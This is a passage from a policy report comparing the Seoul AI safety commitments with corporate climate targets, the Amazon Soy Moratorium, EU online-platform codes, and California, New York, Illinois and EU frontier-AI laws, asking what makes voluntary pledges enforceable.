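Even if a pledge contains no penalty, a government can pressure companies by threatening to legislate if they do too little. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a bargain between a regulator and a polluter under such a threat. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million. If the company thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, it should accept voluntary measures costing up to $50 million to avoid it. At a 5% chance, it should accept no more than $5 million. The company signs in both cases, but it needs to promise less when the threat is weaker.

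When several companies are involved, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. An agreement may still be possible. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some companies have an incentive to take part even while the rest free-ride, which is roughly the pattern among the Seoul signatories.

The theory fits much of what happened in Britain and America. The threat of a British law faded after 2024, and Anthropic cited a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic also blamed competition. The White House accord fits the theory less well, because the companies accepted auditors on the same day Trump promised not to limit AI development. They may have been worried about a later Congress, or just about public opinion.

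Other work suggests that threats of regulation are less reliable than the simple model implies. Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004) showed that greater uncertainty about whether a law will pass can lead companies to do either more or less voluntarily. Meyer describes a case in intermodal transport (freight that moves between ships, trains and lorries) where the industry believed the European Commission's threat but still did not regulate itself in the way the theory predicted. Companies can also offer modest measures early to make legislators lose interest.

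### The case for soft pledges

Defenders of the Seoul commitments can reasonably point out that most countries had no alternative in 2024. Their best argument is speed. Sixteen companies signed six months after the Bletchley summit, and 12 of the eventual 20 signatories had published at least a draft framework within a year. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect 20 months after Seoul, and Britain never passed its promised law. The deadline probably explains much of the companies' speed, though Anthropic's framework predated the summit.

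The Seoul pledge drew companies from many countries, but those outside the United States were much less likely to follow through. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight of the original 16 signatories as having made promises at Bletchley, and describes that earlier list as Western-centric. Seoul added companies from China, South Korea and the Emirates, a group that no single country's law could have bound. By spring 2025, nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework or a draft, but only three of the nine from elsewhere had done so (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Companies followed through most where they had already faced scrutiny at home. The White House commitments show a similar pattern, as the six companies that Wang and colleagues scored highest all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

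Voluntary pledges do set a public standard, and campaigners used this one to get answers from Google that no law then required. A standard also helps a careful company justify the cost of testing to its investors. Evidence from the chemical industry offers some support. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies once the industry had a self-regulatory body. This benefits the companies, but the public gains only if they have also become safer. If they have not, a standard that reassures investors and voters may do harm by reducing the pressure to improve. Pledges on climate and online platforms have a longer record on this point.

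The remaining argument is that a pledge makes later legislation easier. Companies work out which procedures are practical, and legislators can then require them with less risk of writing a foolish rule. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it remained to be seen whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that scholars have concentrated on how soft and hard law replace or support each other and neglected how often they work against each other.

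South Korea and Britain announced the Seoul commitments together. South Korea made risk assessment compulsory for the largest models, though its law might have been much the same without the summit. Britain, however, dropped its plan to make the companies' testing agreements binding.

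## Corporate climate and deforestation pledges

More than a thousand companies had climate targets due in 2020, so researchers could check whether these voluntary promises were kept. Most of the companies reported success, but nearly a third had stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome. Those that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. The best evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what companies do comes from Brazil, where soy traders refused for almost 20 years to buy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. They abandoned that pact in January 2026, after the country's largest soy-growing state passed a law taking tax breaks away from companies that took part.

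### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies drawn from CDP, the largest source of companies' climate disclosures. Each company had a target that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either its direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. The table shows how the targets ended and how many companies in each group got publicity for the outcome.

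| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release | Received media coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company had not reached it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Finnair dropped its 2020 target from its financial statements and promised instead to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Other companies were probably going to miss their targets. Where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from a company's own emissions figures, 63% would have missed the target. The pandemic explains few of these cases, because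 only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020.

The true success rate may be lower, because companies reported their own progress to CDP and the sample leaves out those that stopped reporting to it altogether.

Jiang and colleagues compared the 88 companies that missed their targets with those that met them, to see whether anyone penalised the failures. The failing companies' share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the news. Their shareholders did not file more environmental proposals, and media coverage did not become more hostile. Rating agencies did not generally lower the companies' environmental scores, although MSCI gave lower scores to those that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures, the study could have failed to detect a small penalty, but a large one would probably have shown up.

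Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved a company's media coverage and environmental ratings. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose nothing if it later missed it. The AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments were in much the same position.

Kraft Heinz and FedEx may have faced greater consequences. After headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their shares fell 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what the market's movement would have predicted, and shareholders submitted environmental proposals at both companies the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares. Every company whose failure made the news had already admitted it in its own sustainability report. Only a third of the companies that missed their targets and had a report did so. Jiang and colleagues worry that publicity therefore punishes companies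 that admit failure more than those that hide it. The same happened to xAI when it was open about Grok Code Fast 1's score.

Disclosure laws did not solve the problem. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of the companies let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Companies under closer watch may prefer deleting a target to missing it, or companies elsewhere may report their successes less reliably. A disclosure rule therefore needs to cover abandoned promises as well as current ones, as the Seoul clause on change arguably does.

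### A public label for lapsed commitments

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit that checks companies' climate targets, introduced a mild penalty for companies that fail to follow through. A company that publicly commits to setting a target has two years to get one approved. SBTi used to delete companies that missed this deadline from its online list without comment. In November 2022 it announced that, after a six-month grace period, it would keep them on the list with the label "commitment removed", according to S&P Global. When the grace period ended the following summer, more than 100 businesses were affected, according to edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges*. They included Amazon, which later signed the Seoul commitments.

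The label has not stopped companies from letting their promises lapse quietly. In February 2025, New Zealand's public broadcaster quoted Pii-Tuulia Nikula, a researcher in sustainable business, as saying that several companies there had publicised joining the scheme and then dropped out without an announcement (RNZ 2025). But Nikula could point to the expired commitments in SBTi's database because SBTi now labels them instead of deleting the companies' names. Under the earlier practice, an outsider would have needed an old copy of the list to find them.

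A label would also suit the Seoul commitments, and it avoids the drawbacks of removing a company from the list. On its own web page, the British government could label the signatories that have no framework.

However, a label for missing paperwork does not show whether a company carries out its plans. The NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* criticises the current system because it "rewards ambition over action", with little scrutiny of whether companies deliver. SBTi published a new version of its standard on 11 June 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* describes it as increasing companies' accountability for implementing targets as well as setting them. It is too early to know whether the new version will have that effect.

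### The end of the banking alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 with UN backing, promised to align their lending with international climate goals. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Major banks began leaving in late 2024 for fear of antitrust lawsuits, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure*, and more left after Donald Trump took office. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership itself breached competition law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The alliance loosened its rules, but on 3 October 2025 it announced that its remaining members had voted to close it.

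A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left, according to ESG Dive (2025). When it announced new terms that October, it no longer asked members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

In these accounts, banks left because membership had become a legal risk and leaving had few consequences, not because they had been caught missing targets. AI developers that agreed on common limits could likewise be accused of acting as a cartel.

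A company that leaves a joint pledge may still keep the commitments it required. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its own climate goals but the other five major American banks kept theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, considers those goals too weak.

### Forest pledges that companies did not carry out

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, a trade body for large retailers and manufacturers, resolved to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Its members missed the goal. Because the target was collective and covered several commodities, including soy, palm oil and beef, it was hard to accuse any single member of breaking it. The resolution also set no penalty for members that did little.

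Soy is a closer comparison, because traders made pledges in two neighbouring regions of Brazil and carried them out in only one. According to a study summarised by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, the Amazon pledge cut direct deforestation for soy by 57% between 2006 and 2015 in the municipalities it covered. In the Cerrado, a region of savanna and woodland next to the Amazon, seven companies that handled 66% of soy production had adopted pledges, but none seemed to have fully implemented them. The study estimated that deforestation for soy there could have been 46% lower if they had.

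### How the Amazon Soy Moratorium worked

Companies did carry out one pledge, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which began with a threat to soy traders' sales. In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of rainforest. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign came close to triggering a widespread boycott, particularly in Europe. By July, two trade associations whose members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy had announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared land. They kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016.

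A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the system. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe a yearly cycle with four main steps:

1. The group commissioned maps of where soy was growing and concentrated on municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of it. In the 2018/19 season the monitored area was equivalent to 98% of the soy area, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*.
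2. It compared these maps with the government's satellite record of deforestation, looking for soy on land cleared after July 2008. (The cut-off was originally July 2006.) It checked clearings larger than 25 hectares.
3. It used a public land registry, more satellite data and field visits to identify the farm responsible.
4. It gave the traders a list of offending farms, which they had to check before buying.

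The ban covered land cleared after the cut-off for as long as the pact lasted, whereas Brazil's Forest Code lets an owner eventually remedy an illegal clearing. This lowered the value of cleared forest even for cattle ranchers, who might otherwise have hoped to sell it to a soy farmer later. Compliance was high. The working group found only 64,316 hectares of soy in violation, or 1.4% of all the soy grown in the Amazon.

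### How much forest it saved

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon came from directly converting forest before the moratorium. That share fell to nearly zero afterwards, although the soy area more than tripled. This comparison cannot show how much of the drop was due to the traders' pact, because the government was also tightening enforcement and deforestation had started falling before the pact began in 2006.

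To isolate the soy moratorium's effect, Heilmayr and colleagues combined three comparisons of deforestation across about 279,000 grid points: before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the nearby Cerrado, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. Government enforcement in the Amazon should have affected both kinds of land, and a fall in soy prices should have affected both regions. Only the moratorium should have had a particular effect on Amazon land suitable for soy.

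On soy-suitable land, the annual deforestation rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. On unsuitable land the difference was 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. In the full model, the moratorium's estimated effect was 0.66 points a year. Soy-suitable land in the Amazon was actually deforested at 1.1% a year from 2006 to 2016, which implies a rate of nearly 1.8% without the moratorium. By the study's estimate, the moratorium reduced deforestation there by 35% and saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, with a wide margin of error of 9,000 square kilometres either way.

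The study also found that the moratorium had no detectable effect where the working group did not monitor and farmers had not registered their land, even though it nominally applied there too. Where the group monitored and farmers had registered, the annual rate of deforestation fell by 1.5 points. Monitoring was not assigned at random, so the monitored places may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if farmers responded to the risk of losing their buyers.

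Critics of the estimate mainly object that some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this close to the Amazon's border but could not rule it out farther away. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria and Garrett, 2022) estimated that clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancels 43% to 50% of the forest that such soy policies save. If that applied to the 18,000 square kilometres, the net saving would still be substantial, at about 9,000 to 10,000. This adjustment is rough because the paper's estimate covers proposed policies as well as the moratorium.

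The moratorium also did not apply to the Cerrado, where most Brazilian soy grows. According to Re Soil Foundation (2022), researchers think this limited its effect and believe company pledges should not replace government forest policy. Heilmayr and colleagues partly agree. They credit the moratorium with only a quarter of the decline in deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Amazon and consider the public satellite data and land registry essential to the moratorium.

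### Why the traders left

Farmers had long complained that the moratorium was stricter than the law. Landowners in the Amazon must preserve 80% of their land and may clear the rest, but the traders also refused soy from legally cleared land. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, responded with a law that removed tax incentives from companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements. Brazil's antitrust agency also investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel.

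The traders communicated their decision to leave the soy moratorium on 25 December 2025, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Their association, Abiove, announced its withdrawal on 5 January, and companies outside the association, including Amaggi and Glencore, also left. By July, the moratorium's website listed no companies as signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

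Rausch and colleagues dispute the economic case against the moratorium. They calculate that ending it would free only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land suitable for soy, mostly on properties that do not grow soy, and they found no sign that it had lowered the prices farmers received. If it ends, they expect an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 670,000. The forecast builds on the 2020 estimate and shares its uncertainty. Some of them work for WWF or Greenpeace, which took part in the working group and in the court case.

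On 12 August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court found the Amazon soy moratorium constitutional but upheld the state laws that penalise companies for joining it. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, noted that Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the pact as abandoned on 30 November.

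Buyers had less influence by then than in 2006. Europe, where the boycott threat was strongest, now takes less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports, according to a critic of the pact quoted in NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. The traders had complied for years because refusing some farmers' soy protected their sales, and they left once a state government made staying more expensive than leaving.

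### Which of these features AI pledges have

The table compares the moratorium with the 2020 climate targets and the Seoul commitments.

| Feature | Soy moratorium | Climate targets due in 2020 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could check | Forest clearing, by satellite | Mostly companies' own figures | Published frameworks and reports, but rarely the tests behind them |
| Common standard | One cut-off date for all farms | Each company chose its own target | One deadline for frameworks, but each company sets its own risk thresholds |
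| Record of breaches | A yearly list of farms | No official list | No official list, though watchdogs keep their own |
| Direct cost of a breach | Loss of most buyers | None that researchers could detect in general | None in the text |
| Coverage | Buyers of about 90% of the Amazon's soy | Companies that chose to set targets | Most leading American developers but few Chinese ones |

The Seoul commitments therefore share the moratorium's fixed date and some of its breadth. The date alone did not get every signatory to publish a framework, and 40% of the 20 companies still had none ten months after it. That share is close to the 39% of climate targets that failed or disappeared, but 20 companies are too few for the similarity to mean much.

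Under the soy moratorium, traders promised to refuse soy from farmers who failed the check, so most of the cost fell on farmers rather than on the traders themselves. Traders could still buy plenty of soy grown on land cleared before 2008. The Seoul signatories promised to restrain themselves, which puts them closer to the farmers than to the traders. The nearest equivalent to the traders would be large customers or cloud companies that refused to do business with a developer that had no safety framework.

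The comparison is weakest on measurement. A satellite can photograph a clearing without the owner's permission, and the evidence remains visible for years. Emissions are harder to check, since outsiders can estimate them from a company's fuel use and output, but Jiang and colleagues still had to rely mainly on what companies reported. Among AI commitments, a late model card is as easy to spot as a cleared forest, but a skipped or unfinished test for dangerous abilities leaves no visible sign outside the company. An outside group that tests the model later can measure its abilities but may not learn what the developer knew at release.

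AI developers are much easier to watch than a thousand companies with climate targets. The press covered only three of the 88 failed targets, while Transformer noticed Google's missing system card within a week. Lack of attention may explain why companies faced so few consequences for missing climate targets, but it is a poor explanation for the missing AI frameworks, which The Midas Project publicised soon after the deadline.

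## Voluntary codes for online platforms

Years before they signed the Seoul commitments, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined two voluntary European Union codes for online platforms, a 2016 code on illegal hate speech and a 2018 code on disinformation. In 2025 the EU tied both codes to the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. Shortly before it did so with the disinformation code, the big platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had promised.

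### Outside groups count the removals

Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to the hate speech code on 31 May 2016. They promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then arranged for charities and a few public bodies to test them. For about six weeks at a time, these groups reported posts they considered illegal under national law, and recorded how quickly the company responded and whether it removed the post. Twelve groups in nine countries made 600 reports in the first round, according to the Commission. In the seventh round, 36 groups in 21 countries made 3,634.

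| Results published | Share of reported posts removed | Share of reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| May 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 81% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90.4% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |

The early improvement was large, and the European Commission's *Progress on combating hate speech online through the EU Code of conduct* (2019) credited the code with it and listed other changes since 2016. Users who reported a post had rarely received an answer, but by 2019 about two thirds of reports got one. Companies had also started publishing figures on the hate speech they removed.

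It is hard to say how much of this came from the testing. In 2017 Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. The steepest rise in removals came while that law was pending, and companies that hired more reviewers because of it could have used them across Europe.

Results declined after 2020, even though the outside groups used the same method throughout and the Commission kept publishing a score for each company. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of posts removed fell by about seven percentage points and the share reviewed quickly fell by 26. The prospect of a law didn't prevent the decline either, since the EU was completing the Digital Services Act at the time. The code had no penalty for coming last, and Twitter had the lowest removal rate among the large platforms in all seven rounds, although its rate rose from 19% to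 45%.

The removal rate is also a rough measure. The groups chose which posts to report, and the Commission warned that the figures were not statistically representative of the amount of illegal hate speech online. YouTube removed 79.7%, 58.8% and 90.4% of reported posts in three consecutive rounds, and these swings probably reflect differences in the samples as well as in YouTube's conduct. New companies also joined between rounds, so the averages don't always cover the same platforms.

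A more serious problem is that companies could often tell who was reporting. Groups with "trusted flagger" status had a special channel, which they often used to resubmit posts that a company had left up after an ordinary report. In the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), the gap in removal rates between the two channels was 25.4 percentage points, up from 13.5 a year earlier. The average removal rate is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user could expect.

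A 100% removal rate was not the right target either, because a platform could raise its rate by deleting lawful speech. Facebook disagreed with the groups about 15.5% of the posts they reported in 2022. The Commission had called a rate of just over 70% satisfactory, because the line between illegal and protected speech is often hard to draw.

### A disinformation code that companies graded themselves

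The platforms and advertising associations wrote the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation themselves, in a forum that the Commission convened. It had 15 commitments on subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts and access to data for researchers. Each company picked the ones it considered relevant (Twitter left out two) and reported on its own progress once a year.

Under the code, the main platforms began labelling political advertisements in the EU and putting them in public archives before the 2019 European elections. But the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) found the platforms' reporting poor. Companies often gave figures for the whole EU or the whole world, so nobody could judge what they had done in any one country. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months. The code also lacked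 common indicators for comparing platforms and agreed definitions for some of its terms. Signatories had promised to work out a definition of "issue-based advertising", but only Facebook produced one.

The companies had also promised to choose an independent organisation to review their reports, but they never managed to engage one. The only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion, which the staff pointed out depended on the companies' willingness to expel a fellow member.

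The stronger 2022 version addressed many of these complaints. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, with set indicators that companies were often supposed to report by country. The large platforms now had to report twice a year, according to *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), an evaluation by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation.

Platforms' reports were still not very informative after the templates improved. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported about their work with fact-checkers against a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. It rated every company's compliance as partial or low on each of three commitments, and Microsoft's as low on all three. Meta reported partnerships with 29 fact-checking organisations but did not name them or say where they were. The fact-checkers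 said they rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people.

The survey was small. Respondents assessed 18 agreements with Facebook but only four with TikTok, whose ratings were among the worst. As with Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, low marks for reporting do not prove that a company did nothing. Still, after six years and one thorough rewrite, outsiders could not tell how well the code was working, whereas under the hate speech code they had at least been able to count results.

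### Twitter leaves the code

In May 2023, Twitter became the first large platform to quit the EU's disinformation code. In February of that year, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, the Commission had said that Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitments on fact-checkers. Twitter was the only major platform that had not submitted a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

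The code could not stop Twitter from leaving, since any signatory may withdraw by giving notice. But Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, could point to a binding law, which no summit host has been able to do with the Seoul signatories. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation from 25 August, as DW's *EU* (2023) reported. This slightly simplified the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce serious risks that their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things, but does not ban disinformation itself. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

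In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Act for breaches concerning its paid blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The code also covers the last two, but the Act imposes duties on them whether or not a platform has signed the code, so the fine was not a penalty for leaving. By leaving, X mainly lost the chance to cite the code as evidence that it was reducing risks, and it no longer had to file the reports.

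### What the Digital Services Act added

The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation asked in October 2024 for it to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the change on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025). The code is still voluntary, and a company that breaks it does not thereby break the Act, as *EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA* (King, O'Keeffe and English, 2025) explains. Some accounts overstate its force by calling it legally binding. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the board may "invite" them to take action, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online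 environment*.

The legal weight is indirect and comes in three parts:

- **Evidence of compliance.** The Act lists taking part in a code among the ways a very large platform can reduce risks. Full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate measure, according to the European Commission, but a senior official told Euronews (2025) that signing does not "presume innocence".
- **A cost of refusing.** If a company turns down the Commission's invitation to join and gives no proper explanation, the Commission can take that into account when deciding whether it has broken the Act.
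- **A yearly audit.** Independent auditors check whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it signed. After a negative finding, it has a month to respond to their recommendations.

If a platform promises to work with fact-checkers and then stops, the auditors report this, and the Commission asks what the platform is doing instead about false claims before an election. If the answer is inadequate, the Commission can fine the platform for failing to reduce the risk, using the broken promise as evidence.

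The audit has a weakness that the White House accord may share. In the preamble to the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), each platform agrees to give auditors the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and these may differ between companies. The think tank interface warned of having no consistent way to evaluate the quality of audits under the Act.

### Promises dropped before the audits began

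The new preamble allowed companies to revise their commitments before the conversion, and they made full use of this. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, reports how many of the 132 possible measures each service had accepted.

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
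| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger (Meta) | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The average fell by 31%. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, because Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing abandoned all of theirs. Every platform also withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data.

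Google's reason was that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which closely follows the preamble's grounds for dropping a commitment. LinkedIn considered such measures disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk. TikTok kept some fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same, which is similar to OpenAI's clause about rivals. Meta kept nearly all of its own but warned that it would continue to review them.

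The fact-checkers' network EFCSN (2025) pointed out that YouTube could avoid an audit of these commitments by leaving early. The timing supports this explanation but also fits a political one. Donald Trump took office that January, and two weeks earlier Meta had announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Some cuts were more innocent. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped measures on political advertising because they did not accept it, although Democracy Reporting International wanted them to keep reporting on how they enforced their bans.

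LinkedIn gave a better reason for some of its other withdrawals, arguing that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague to audit. A vague promise can stand for years if nobody checks it, but an auditor has to decide what it means. The Seoul commitments contain many similarly vague terms, so a government that proposed to audit them should expect signatories to ask for clearer wording first.

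It is not yet clear whether the audits make companies keep their remaining promises. The first reports since the conversion cover only July to December 2025, according to the European Commission.

### An election accord with no law behind it

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, 20 technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It covered AI-generated audio, video and images that faked what candidates or officials said or did, or misled voters about when, where and how to vote. The companies promised "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). At least eight of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, later signed the commitments at Seoul. X also signed the accord, nine months after leaving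 the EU's disinformation code, so leaving that code evidently did not keep it out of the accord.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, called the eight pledges "entirely unenforceable" that year. CyberScoop reported that by May, researchers and policymakers were complaining of too little concrete action.

A year after the signing, when the accord had 27 signatories, the Brennan Center rated the substance and completeness of what companies said they had done. It accepted those claims in good faith and did not verify them, according to its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The ratings therefore can't show whether a company's precautions stopped any deepfakes. Even though the Center took companies at their word, its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that voluntary commitments were "no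 substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight".

Part of the difficulty was that the accord had few concrete benchmarks, as an article in Just Security noted. It also covered only the 2024 elections. Once those were over, companies did not have to withdraw, as Twitter had done, or explain which promises they were dropping, as Google and Microsoft had to do in Brussels. A company that left the Seoul commitments would be in a similar position in most countries, but in the EU the AI Act would still apply to its models.

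## When a broken safety promise has legal consequences

Breaking a voluntary safety promise can have legal consequences in two ways. Legislators can write the promise into law, as California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done with much of what companies promised at Seoul. Regulators, consumers and investors can also use existing laws against misleading business claims, which also cover claims about AI safety. However, these laws work poorly against promises as vague as the Seoul ones.

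### State laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature made reporting compulsory because it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (law reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

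The full duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers with lower revenue only have to report basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

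A company that fails to follow its own framework violates California law and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty. Companies write these frameworks themselves, and the state does not approve them in advance.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each subject on a list, such as risk thresholds, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. This small difference could matter in a dispute over a vague framework. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also add reporting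 requirements without new legislation.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A pre-signing version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also lets the auditor see unredacted versions of what the company has published. The White House accord has no such rules for its auditors.

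The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company gained $30 million by releasing a model three weeks early, and a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be imposed, would cancel only about 3% of that. Legislators had considered much larger fines. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes that narrowed SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 also doesn't explain how to count violations. A report that is three weeks late could count as one violation or as a new one every day, which would greatly change the total fine.

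### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

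A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signatories write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did that month, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

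The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since that month, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not delay the dates for general-purpose models.

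The table compares the four laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
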